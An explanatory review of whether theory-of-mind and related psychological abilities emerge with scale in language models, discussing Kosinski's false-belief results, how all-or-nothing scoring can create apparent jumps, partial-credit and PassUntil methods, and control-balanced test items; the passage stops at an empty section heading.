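# Testing whether psychological abilities in language models appear with scale: continuous scoring, item response theory and open model suites

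## Claims that psychological abilities appear as language models grow

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the past few years, psychologists and AI researchers have given them tests written for people, including reasoning puzzles, analogies, and stories about what one character thinks another knows. Small models mostly fail these tests and large ones often pass. Some researchers have concluded that psychological abilities "emerge" in language models, meaning that small models lack them and large ones have them, with a more or less sudden change in between. Psychologists care about this claim because it bears on the old question of how much of our understanding of other minds a learner could pick up from language alone. People who build or regulate AI have a more practical concern, since abilities that appear without warning are hard to prepare for.

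### How a language model works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "John will look for the cat in the", a model might give "basket" a probability of 0.7 and "box" 0.2, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. To write a sentence, the program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

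The calculation depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind many of the early claims, has 175 billion parameters and a pretraining text of more than 400 billion tokens. "Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, or the amount of computation that the two imply. Developers can also save copies of the model partway through training, called checkpoints, so that researchers can compare the same model after different amounts of training.

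A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It just continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. In post-training, the developer teaches it to answer by training it further on instructions paired with good responses, on people's ratings of its answers or, in newer models, on problems with checkable solutions, which teaches it to reason at length before answering. Post-training can change test scores a great deal without changing the number of parameters.

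### What "emergent" means

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...", and adds that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes this as the first definition made for language models and the one researchers use most.

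The claim that abilities emerge with scale has two parts. The first is that they appear sharply, with performance staying near chance until models reach some threshold of scale and then climbing well above it. A standard example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models score close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, and then the score jumps at 13 billion parameters. For LaMDA, a Google model, the jump comes at 68 billion. The threshold for an ability therefore seems to vary between models, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it.

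The other claim is that smaller models' results are a poor guide to what larger models will be able to do. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a change to either.

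How sharply an ability appears is separate from how predictable it is. A steep rise in scores is predictable if an underlying measure, such as the probability of the right answer, has been rising smoothly, and a gradual rise can still surprise people who couldn't tell when it would start. Wei and colleagues conceded that marking long answers as simply right or wrong may make steady gains look like a sudden jump, and other researchers have since pressed this objection much harder.

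### A story about a cat

Most of the argument over psychological abilities has been about theory of mind, the capacity to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Its best-known test is the false-belief task. Michal Kosinski of Stanford University used this one in the manuscript *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023):

John and Mark are in a room with a cat, a basket and a box. John shuts the cat in the basket and leaves for school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to the box, shuts the box and leaves for work. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. Where will he look?

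The cat is in the box, but John hasn't had a chance to find out, so a reader who separates his belief from the facts will expect him to look in the basket. Kosinski asked models to complete a sentence about where John will look, and GPT-4 answered "basket" in 99.4% of 1,000 attempts. He also asked them to complete a sentence about what the cat jumps out of, to check that they had followed the story.

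One correct answer is weak evidence, because a model could pass by always naming the object's first location or by assuming that the main character is always mistaken. Researchers therefore add true-belief controls, in which the character knows the true situation. Kosinski wrote three for each story. In the story about the cat, John watches the move, or Mark phones to tell him about it, or Mark plays with the cat and then puts it back in the basket. Each scenario also has a version with the basket and box swapped. That makes eight scenarios with two unfinished sentences each, and a model got credit for the task only if it completed all sixteen correctly.

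### The scores that made the question prominent

Kosinski's first results did not include these true-belief controls. His 2023 preprint, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested models on 40 false-belief tasks. He reported that models from before 2020 showed almost no ability to solve the tasks, and that successive versions of GPT-3 improved from the level of a three-and-a-half-year-old child to that of a seven-year-old.

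Ullman (2023) soon replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, showing that the newest GPT-3 gave wrong answers after small changes to the stories, such as making a container transparent. He concluded that theory of mind had "probably not" emerged. Kosinski objected that a few hand-picked failures are weak evidence of how often a model succeeds, but he also rewrote his items and added the controls. PNAS published the revised study as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). It covered 11 models and 40 tasks, half about moved objects like the cat and half about containers with misleading labels.

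| Model | Parameters | Solved, preprint of March 2023 | Solved, article of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-001 | 175 billion (estimate) | about 40% | 0% |
| GPT-3-davinci-002 | 175 billion (estimate) | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 175 billion (estimate) | 90% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | 175 billion (estimate) | not reported | 20% |
| GPT-4 | unknown | 95% | 75% |

Scores fell most for the older models under the stricter test. GPT-3-davinci-003 fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% when it also had to pass the controls. GPT-4 kept most of its score and matched six-year-old children. Kosinski interpreted this as evidence that its success was robust, and suggested that something like theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of better language skills. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, did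 not consider the controls sufficient and asked for tests of other simple explanations, including associative learning. Requiring sixteen correct answers out of sixteen raises a separate problem, and other researchers have recalculated the scores without that requirement.

People still repeat two other claims from the same period. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-3-davinci-003 matched or beat university students on most of the paper's analogy problems. They called the ability emergent, although they mainly evaluated that one model. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, reported that a human-like tendency to give tempting wrong answers grew with model size and then vanished. GPT-3-davinci-003 gave such an answer to 86.7% of their trick puzzles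 in arithmetic and logic, whereas GPT-4 got 97% of the whole test right. Researchers have since retested language models on both kinds of task.

### Why these comparisons cannot show a jump with scale

The table's second column makes it hard to attribute the scores to size. In the preprint, scores rose from 40% to 90% across three models with the same estimated number of parameters. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, solved none of the tasks in the later article. Something other than parameter count separated these models. It may have been post-training, different data or more computation, but OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell which. Hagendorff and Fabi faced the same lack of detail when they tried to explain why the trick questions had stopped working on GPT-4.

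GPT-4 is the only model in the study that scored above 20%, and its size is unknown. No model scored between 20% and 75%, so the results are consistent with either a sudden jump or a steady rise. The paper *Making sense of transformer success* nevertheless interprets Kosinski's results as showing no theory of mind below 100 billion parameters, the level of a three-year-old at 175 billion and that of a seven-year-old at more than a trillion. The last figure cannot come from Kosinski, who listed GPT-4's size as unknown, and the 100-billion threshold ignores BLOOM.

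*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much post-training alone can do. The researchers wrote seven short stories with true-or-false statements about nested mental states, from two levels ("I think that you believe") up to six, and compared five models with a large sample of British adults. GPT-4 judged 89% of the statements correctly and the adults 90%. The adults did clearly better at the fifth level. At the sixth, GPT-4 scored 93% and the adults 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant. LaMDA scored 50% by answering "true" to every statement.

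PaLM and Flan-PaLM have the same 540 billion parameters and the same pretraining. The only difference is that Google trained Flan-PaLM further to follow instructions. PaLM scored 59% and Flan-PaLM scored 84%. If the study had included only Flan-PaLM and the much smaller GPT-3.5, which scored 52%, the gap would have looked like an effect of size. Street and colleagues do suggest a threshold between 175 and 540 billion parameters, above which post-training can bring out the ability. This is a guess based on five models from two companies, and they call for testing it on a larger set of models with public sizes and training methods. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues make a similar criticism of the field, where much published work relies on a few closed models. Their own study uses 41 models with downloadable parameters.

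### Where newer models stand

Scores from 2023 are now out of date, including some that were published recently. Street and colleagues published in January 2026 but queried their models between February 2023 and January 2024. There is now little left to measure on the classic stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 cat-and-basket stories, including harder ones about what one character believes another believes, and all three models got every one right. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task. On the kinds that earlier test collections had covered, average accuracy clustered between 90% and 100%.

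Newer tests go beyond questions about a story. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models move characters and objects around a simulated building so that a given character would end up with a given belief, true or false. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its results varied more between settings than theirs did. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 was better than people at a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent reasons at different depths.

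Models still have some odd weaknesses. Nearly every model failed two of the altered stories that de Haan and colleagues modelled on Ullman's. In one, a character leaves a flower on top of a chest and somebody moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and gave the stock answer, which was wrong. Models also trail people on FANToM, a larger test from 2023 about who knows what in a group conversation. The post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a rerun in which GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 on the strictest measure, which requires every question about a conversation to be answered correctly. People score 87.5, and GPT-4 had scored 12.3.

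Small models perform much less evenly across theory of mind tasks. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, identified what a character knew or believed 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Reminding the model of the character's mental state in the prompt raised the second figure to 63.2%. Whether such a model appears to have theory of mind therefore depends on the test question and the prompt.

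Some researchers now take success on the standard theory-of-mind stories as given and study the mechanism. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) worked mainly with the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They traced its success in part to components that respond to any mismatch between a representation and the world, whether the representation is an outdated photograph or a person's mistaken belief. High scores from the largest models cannot show how the ability appears as models grow.

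To test whether a psychological ability appears with scale, a researcher has to start with the scoring, because all-or-nothing scores can produce a jump by themselves. The researcher then needs test items with controls, a way of reading answers from the model's probabilities, and a format that small models can handle. A statistical model can then separate the models' ability from the difficulty of the items. These steps should come before choosing model families with many sizes and saved checkpoints, plotting the curve and checking it for a jump. False-belief stories have been studied most thoroughly in this way, both across finished models and during training. Work on persuasion, pragmatic language and other social tasks offers a comparison.

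## All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

Suppose a test asks for a five-digit number and gives a mark only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time will pass about 8% of the items, and a larger model that gets each digit right 90% of the time will pass about 59%. The larger model makes a quarter as many errors per digit, but on a chart of the marks it would look as if it had an ability the smaller model lacks. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this effect explains many reports of emergent abilities. Their main examples come from arithmetic, but Kosinski's rule for false-belief tasks is even stricter, with one mark given only for sixteen correct answers.

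### How smooth progress turns into a jump

The argument starts from the loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss falls smoothly as the models in a family grow, roughly as a power law:

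loss(N) = (N/c)^α

N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Multiplying N by a fixed factor always divides the loss by another fixed factor. The argument works for any loss that falls smoothly as N grows, even if it doesn't follow this exact formula.

Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the chance p that the model produces the correct token is

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

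Now suppose the answer is L tokens long and the marker wants all of them right. If the model's chance on each token is p, however it did on the others, then

chance of a fully correct answer ≈ p^L

A marker who counts mistakes instead would expect to find L(1 − p) wrong tokens. For an answer of five tokens, the two ways of marking give these results:

| Loss per token | Chance that a token is right (p) | Chance that all five are right (p^5) | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
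|---|---|---|---|
| 2.04 | 0.13 | 0.00004 | 4.35 |
| 1.02 | 0.36 | 0.006 | 3.2 |
| 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 2 |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Each row has about half the loss of the row above it. Under a power law, each halving of the loss requires multiplying the number of parameters by the same factor (ten, if α is about −0.3), so these six models would be roughly evenly spaced on the usual chart, which plots size on a logarithmic scale. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for the first two models and then climbs to 77%.

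Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model in the second row should pass 0.6 items out of 100 on average, so it will more likely than not score zero. A 100-item test cannot measure a success rate much below 1%, which Schaeffer and colleagues call a lack of resolution. Having few large models to test also makes the jump look sharper, because the steep part of the curve may fall between two model sizes.

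Multiple-choice questions can produce a jump in scores even though they don't require long answers. A model usually scores 1 if it gives the right option the highest probability and 0 if it doesn't. With two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.49 scores 0, and a model that gives it 0.51 scores 1. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, moves only from 0.52 to 0.48 (lower is better). The total score on a test of such items jumps if models pass 0.5 on most of them at about the same size, and rises gradually if they pass it at many different sizes.

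The formula p^L assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. Their derivation also treats the error rate as the same for every token and ignores answers that are too long or too short. The independence assumption matters most. If a model's errors always came together, so that it got either every token right or every token wrong, the share of fully correct answers would equal p and there would be no distortion. Real errors fall between this extreme and full independence, so p^L is a rough guide to how much a strict rule can distort a curve.

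### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3's jump in arithmetic. They gave four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, problems in multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, scores on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. They then marked the same outputs by edit distance, the fewest token additions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the right one, and scores rose smoothly with model size. When they returned to exact marking but used many more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly as p^L as answers got longer.

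The curve rests on only four models, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next, so a sudden change between those two sizes could go unnoticed. But the rescoring does show that the smaller models' wrong answers got closer to the right ones as size increased, a trend that was not visible under exact-match scoring.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined which metrics the reported jumps depended on in BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks on which developers had reported results for many model families. Their "emergence score" divides the difference between a family's best and worst results by the typical change in results from one model size to the next, so one big change among many small ones gives a high score. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed signs of emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled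 by hand, two metrics, exact string match and the right-or-wrong multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

That 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use these two metrics, since a metric that applies to most tasks would also account for most of the jumps. A comparison within one model family is more convincing. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the researchers rescored the same models on the same questions with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

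They also warned that a few curves will look like jumps by chance. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families make some 88,000 curves (the paper gives the number as around a million, apparently a slip). Anyone who picks out the most striking curves afterwards should allow for chance.

In the last test, the researchers tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, an "ability" to rebuild images suddenly appeared. They got the same result with networks that classified handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can produce a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language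 models arose that way.

The paper became more cautious between its two versions. The preprint calls the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". The published version calls it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and adds a limitations section stressing that language models may still have emergent abilities. *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, followed the bolder version and told readers not to worry about stumbling on artificial general intelligence by accident. That goes well beyond the evidence, because people can use a smooth underlying measure as a warning only if they are tracking it, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites later work in which some jumps remain under continuous metrics.

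Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, objected to changing the metric because people who want working code or a correct sum care about exact success, and a smoother score does not explain why exact success rose sharply. This is a fair point about usefulness, since a program with one wrong character may be worthless, and a model that starts to write flawless programs has become useful quite suddenly. But a psychologist wants to know whether something new has appeared inside the model, and a jump in exact success is weak evidence of that if steady improvement on the parts of the task would have produced the same curve.

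### Sixteen prompts for one mark

The same arithmetic applies to Kosinski's false-belief tasks. Each answer is a single word, so errors don't compound over a long string of tokens, but they do compound over prompts because a model must get all sixteen right to solve a task. A model that gets three quarters of the prompts right, with independent errors, would solve 0.75^16 of the tasks, or about 1%. On a test of 40 tasks, it would solve none about two times in three. The zeros that Kosinski reported for smaller and older models therefore can't show that those models were guessing.

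We calculated the share of prompts that a model would have got right, given the share of tasks it solved, if its errors were independent. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible shares without any assumption about the errors. A model that solved 20% of the tasks might have failed every prompt in the other tasks, or just one prompt in each.

| Model | Tasks solved | Prompts right, if errors are independent | Lowest and highest possible share of prompts right |
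|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-002 | 5% | 83% | 5% to 94% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 20% | 90% | 20% to 95% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | 20% | 90% | 20% to 95% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 98% | 75% to 98% |

If errors were independent across prompts, the 55-point gap between GPT-3-davinci-003 and GPT-4 would shrink to about eight points when scored by prompt. The models Kosinski tested would then all answer most prompts correctly and differ in how often they make mistakes.

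However, errors on a test like this are not independent. Some stories are harder than others, perhaps because the plot is unusual or the object has an ambiguous name, and a model that misreads a story will probably fail several of its prompts. When errors are concentrated in a few stories, more of the other stories have no errors, so a model can solve the same share of tasks with a lower share of correct prompts. In an extreme case, a model that answered every prompt correctly for a fifth of the stories and guessed between two words on the rest would solve 20% of the tasks with only 60% of its prompts right.

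Errors can also cluster by type of prompt, which has the opposite effect and lowers the share of tasks solved. Suppose a model ignores beliefs and always names the object's real location. It answers every question about the real location correctly, and it also passes the true-belief controls, where the character's belief matches the facts. It fails only the belief question in the false-belief story and in its reversed version. The model therefore gets 14 of 16 prompts right (87.5%) but solves no tasks, whereas independent errors at that rate would leave 12% of tasks solved.

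Kosinski's article contains one clue about which kind of bunching was stronger. GPT-3-davinci-003's score fell from 60% to 20% when he added the true-belief controls, which raised the number of prompts per task from four to sixteen. Extra prompts alone could cause a fall this large, although Kosinski reads such drops as a sign that the older models had relied partly on superficial patterns. If the twelve extra prompts had been exactly as hard as the first four, with independent errors, the score would have fallen even further, to 0.6^4, or 13%. The difference between 13% and 20% would fit errors that bunch by story, which would put the model's true share of correct prompts somewhat below 90%. But the difference is too small to show which kind of bunching was stronger, because Kosinski's 95% confidence interval for the 20% runs from 11% to 29%.

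Prompt-level scores would answer the question directly. The article reports results by task, but Kosinski has published the tasks and code, so other researchers can calculate prompt-level scores for any model they can still run. He also gives the probabilities behind GPT-4's answers to two sample stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In the control where she has looked inside, GPT-4 correctly had her tell a friend about a bag of popcorn in 88.5% of 1,000 attempts. Kosinski scored the answers that models gave at their most repeatable setting, so GPT-4 received the same credit here as it would have for being right every time. He lists such figures for ten of this story's sixteen prompts, and multiplying them gives GPT-4 about an 87% chance of getting all ten right on a random attempt.

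Kosinski counted vague answers as wrong, and under his strict rule a single one fails the model on the whole task. One such answer predicted that a detective believes a container holds "valuable evidence", when the expected answer was "bullets" or "pills". He noted that some of these answers were not clearly mistaken and that follow-up questions would probably have raised the scores. The strict rule also makes the comparison with children harder. His figures for children come from an analysis of 178 studies, and he describes his own marking as stricter than is typical in research on people. A score "on par with six-year-old children" may therefore understate how GPT-4 would have done under the rules used for children.

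### Ways of giving partial credit

The simplest alternative is to score each prompt individually. It is better to report accuracy separately for false-belief prompts, true-belief prompts and questions about the real location than to average over all the prompts, because the model that ignores beliefs would average 87.5%. If a single number is necessary, the average of the false-belief and true-belief accuracies will do. The model that ignores beliefs scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so it averages 50%, the same as a guesser.

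Written answers need a rubric, a set of rules for giving more marks to fuller answers. For the story about the cat, a marker might give no marks for "the box", one for "the basket", and two for an answer that adds that John did not see the cat being moved. Developmental psychologists have long graded children's answers this way. *What is on your mind?* (2020) describes an attempt to automate this marking for two tests, one using short stories and the other clips from a silent film. The system sorted answers to eleven questions into three classes.

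Its results suggest that an automatic marker can look reliable partly because it has learned which mark is usual for each question. The three classes were about equally common overall but not within each question. Within individual questions, the system's accuracy held up, but a measure that weights rare and common classes equally was well below it. Researchers who use a language model as a marker should therefore check it against human markers question by question. They should also check it across models of different sizes, because a marker that is too harsh on clumsy wording would penalise small models most.

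Automatically comparing a response with a reference answer can also produce wrong scores. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), a test about who knows what in a group conversation, let models answer some belief questions in their own words. A separate language model converted each response into a numerical representation of its meaning, and the response was marked correct if this was closer to the right answer than to the wrong one. Nonsense, such as a character's name repeated over and over, sometimes passed, so Kim and colleagues also required the response to share enough words with the right answer.

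Edit distance suits answers that have several parts in a fixed order, such as digits or the steps of a plan. It is of little use on a false-belief question, where "basket" and "box" are one replacement apart and no answer falls between them. Even in arithmetic it measures closeness crudely, because it penalizes a wrong first digit as much as a wrong last digit.

When an answer is a list, the marker can score each entry separately. In one FANToM conversation, Linda, David and Sally know the breed of Linda's dog, but Kailey was out of the room when it came up. Kim and colleagues gave no marks for a list that was incomplete or included an extra name. Scoring each of the four people separately would give three marks out of four to a list that left out only Sally, but also to one that named everybody. Including people who did not know was the more common mistake on these questions.

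Partial marks need not complicate the later analysis. *RankLLM* (2026), a method for ranking models that accounts for question difficulty, uses the same calculation for any mark between 0 and 1 as for right-or-wrong marks.

### Measuring very rare successes

Researchers who care about exact success can keep the strict rule and measure success more finely. Hu and colleagues developed PassUntil for this purpose. The model answers the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, until it has produced a set number of correct answers, r. If that takes K attempts, the model's score on the question is r/K. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and usually allowed at most 100,000 attempts.

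Researchers generally can't skip the sampling and calculate the chance of success from the model's token probabilities. This is because, as Hu and colleagues point out, many questions have more than one acceptable answer, and a model can build the same answer from different tokens. For example, it could write "123" as one token, or as "1" followed by "23".

To test the method, they trained two series of small models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. Models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and this rate rose steadily with size. The derivation above predicts that log(−log(score)) plotted against the logarithm of model size should form a straight line, and the results for three tasks nearly did. One of these tasks was guessing a film's title from emojis, which researchers had often cited as an example of emergence.

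Hu and colleagues then used the smaller models to predict the 2.4-billion-parameter model's performance. They fitted a separate curve to each question, because models reach a perfect score on easy questions while still scoring near zero on hard ones. They emphasise their result on a programming test, where they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and the actual rate was 5.990%. However, the same method overestimated the emoji score by 19%, and all these models are very small by current standards.

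Even with the finer measurements, scores on five of eight tasks that required models to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples rose smoothly but at an accelerating rate, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so the method's "infinite resolution" is limited in practice. Hu and colleagues also proved that if an answer needs several steps, and the success rate of each step follows the straight-line law, progress on the whole answer slows relative to that law because the hardest step limits it. A chain of steps therefore can't explain the accelerating curves.

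The score r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the rate that makes the observed result most probable, but on average it is too high, and the bias can be large when successes are rare. If a model's true success rate is 1 in 1,000 and sampling stops at the first success, the average score will be nearly 7 in 1,000, because occasional early successes produce very high scores. Stopping at the second success still gives roughly double the true rate on average. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead, with r at least 2, removes this bias.

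For theory-of-mind research, a bigger obstacle is that PassUntil works only where guessing scores zero. Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, because a model might produce those by accident. On a question with two possible answers, guessing succeeds half the time, which hides any small improvement. Scoring all sixteen of Kosinski's prompts as one question doesn't quite solve the problem, because guessing would still pass about once in 65,000 attempts, close to the pass rates measured with PassUntil in the smallest models. The method fits open questions better, such as asking a model to explain why John looks in the wrong place.

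### When a strict score is the right one

Kosinski's all-or-nothing rule makes sense because understanding false beliefs means giving different answers to stories that differ only in what the character knows. On this view, the ability is answering every version correctly, and a score on one version alone measures very little.

Questions that all have the same correct answer can mislead under any scoring rule, because scores may reflect a model's answering habits rather than its ability. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on several tests. LLaMA2 beat the human participants only on the faux pas test, in which a speaker says something awkward or hurtful without realising it. When the researchers varied how likely the speaker was to know the relevant facts, they found that this advantage was illusory and may have come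 from a tendency to assume ignorance. GPT models could draw the right inference but did badly on the same test because they were reluctant to commit to a conclusion.

FANToM shows that a model can score well on individual types of question but often fail to answer a whole set of related questions correctly. Kim and colleagues wrote six types of question about each piece of information, all of which require working out who knows it. They call a model's theory of mind "illusory" if it gets some of these right but fails others that need the same reasoning. GPT-4 scored 85.9 and 90.3 out of 100 on two types of yes-or-no question. Even when told to think step by step, it answered a whole set correctly only 26.6% of the time, compared with 87.5% for people. A smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, reached human level on individual question types after training on part of the test, but got only 53.7% of the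 sets completely right.

Part of this difference comes from the scoring rule. The student volunteers answered three questions per set, because Kim and colleagues thought it redundant to ask them the yes-or-no versions as well. The models also had to answer those, for every character in the conversation, which gave them more chances to make a mistake. *HI-TOM* (2023), a test about nested beliefs ("where does Anne think that Sally thinks the ball is?"), has the same problem. It reports ordinary accuracy and a joint accuracy, which counts an answer only if the model also got every simpler question about the same story right. A model that was right 80% of the time at every level, with independent errors, would have a joint accuracy of 80% on the simplest questions and 41% three levels up, even though the more deeply nested questions were no harder for it.

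A researcher can separate consistency from the effect of the all-or-nothing rule by comparing the joint score with the product of the separate scores. FANToM's volunteers worked through 32 sets and got 29 right on each of two groups of questions. If their errors had been independent, they would have got at most 82% of the sets completely right. They got 87.5%, because their mistakes tended to fall in the same sets. A model's joint score clearly above the product shows that its correct answers tend to fall in the same stories, while one equal to the product adds no information to the separate scores. The comparison is especially useful across model sizes, because if the joint score jumps but stays close to the product of smoothly rising separate scores, the scoring rule produced the jump.

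Researchers can also reward consistency without an all-or-nothing rule if the test has closely matched versions of each story. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, generated 200 story templates of this kind. In one, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A researcher can take the probability that the model gives to "oat milk" when Noor misses the swap and subtract the probability it gives when she sees it. A model that always names the original milk scores zero, as does one that always names the milk now in the jug. A model that answers according to what Noor knows scores close to 1, and a model that is only beginning to do so gets a small positive score.

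## Choosing test items and control conditions

Better scoring can remove a false jump from a curve, but the curve still depends on which items the test uses. If models get steadily better at recognising cat-and-basket stories, their scores on a test made of such stories will rise steadily, whether or not they have learned anything about beliefs. Researchers therefore need items that models can't answer correctly through shortcuts such as recognising a familiar kind of story.

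A story that works well with four-year-olds may leave open a shortcut that only a language model would take. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, compare this problem to the mirror test. If a child with a red dot on her forehead sees it in a mirror and reaches for her own forehead, she probably recognises herself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects red. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test would still be reasonable for children, because they don't work that way.

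### One story in sixteen versions

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduces a set of false-belief passages that blocks several shortcuts at once. In one of its 12 scenarios, Sean puts his book in a box and takes a sweater from a basket, and Anna later moves the book from the box to the basket. Sean then comes back into the room wanting to read, and the passage ends with an unfinished sentence about him. Four features of the passage each have two settings, which gives 16 versions of each scenario and 192 passages in all.

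| Feature | One setting | The other setting | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief state | Anna moves the book while Sean is out getting food | Sean watches her move it, then goes out | Always naming the original place, or always naming the real one |
| Knowledge cue | "Sean thinks the book is in the" | "Sean goes to get the book from the" | Treating "thinks" as a sign that Sean is wrong |
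| First location mentioned | The box, where the book starts | The basket, for example because Sean takes out the sweater first | Naming whichever place came first |
| Last location mentioned | The basket, where the book ends up | The box, for example in "to the basket from the box" | Naming whichever place came last |

Every passage mentions each location exactly twice, so counting words doesn't help either.

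This design guarantees that the shortcuts score no better than guessing. For each combination of cue and word order, every scenario has one false-belief passage and one true-belief passage, and their correct answers are opposite. Any rule that uses the cue, the order of mention or both, but not what Sean saw, gives the same answer to both passages. It therefore gets exactly one of each pair right and scores 96 out of 192.

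The same reasoning applies to a subtler shortcut that Hu, Sosa and Ullman describe. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because people keep forks there. In one of the 12 scenarios, somebody moves wine from a garage to a fridge, and a model that just expects wine to be in a fridge will get half of the versions right.

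Models do rely on such cues. GPT-3 favoured the original location when the passage mentioned it first, and in their later study of 41 models, Trott and colleagues found that both people and models favour it after "thinks". According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), sentences that mention only an action make false-belief passages harder for models and true-belief passages easier. A test that used only false-belief stories ending in "thinks" would therefore overstate models' ability.

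The passages use phrases such as "while he is away" and "watches" to convey whether Sean saw the move. A model that had only learned to link these phrases to the two locations could still pass the whole set. To rule this out, a researcher can vary how the character misses the event. Trott, Jones and colleagues take this idea from research on animals, where the philosopher Marta Halina proposed testing whether a chimpanzee treats closed eyes, a barrier and a turned head alike, as situations in which somebody cannot see. A story could likewise have Sean fall asleep, face the wall or stand behind a curtain.

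Adding new scenarios would also help more than adding versions of the existing ones. A model that is confused by the story about the wine may be confused by all 16 versions of it, so the 192 passages provide much less evidence than 192 unrelated passages would. Trott, Jones and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis by letting the effect of belief state differ between scenarios.

### What people score on the same passages

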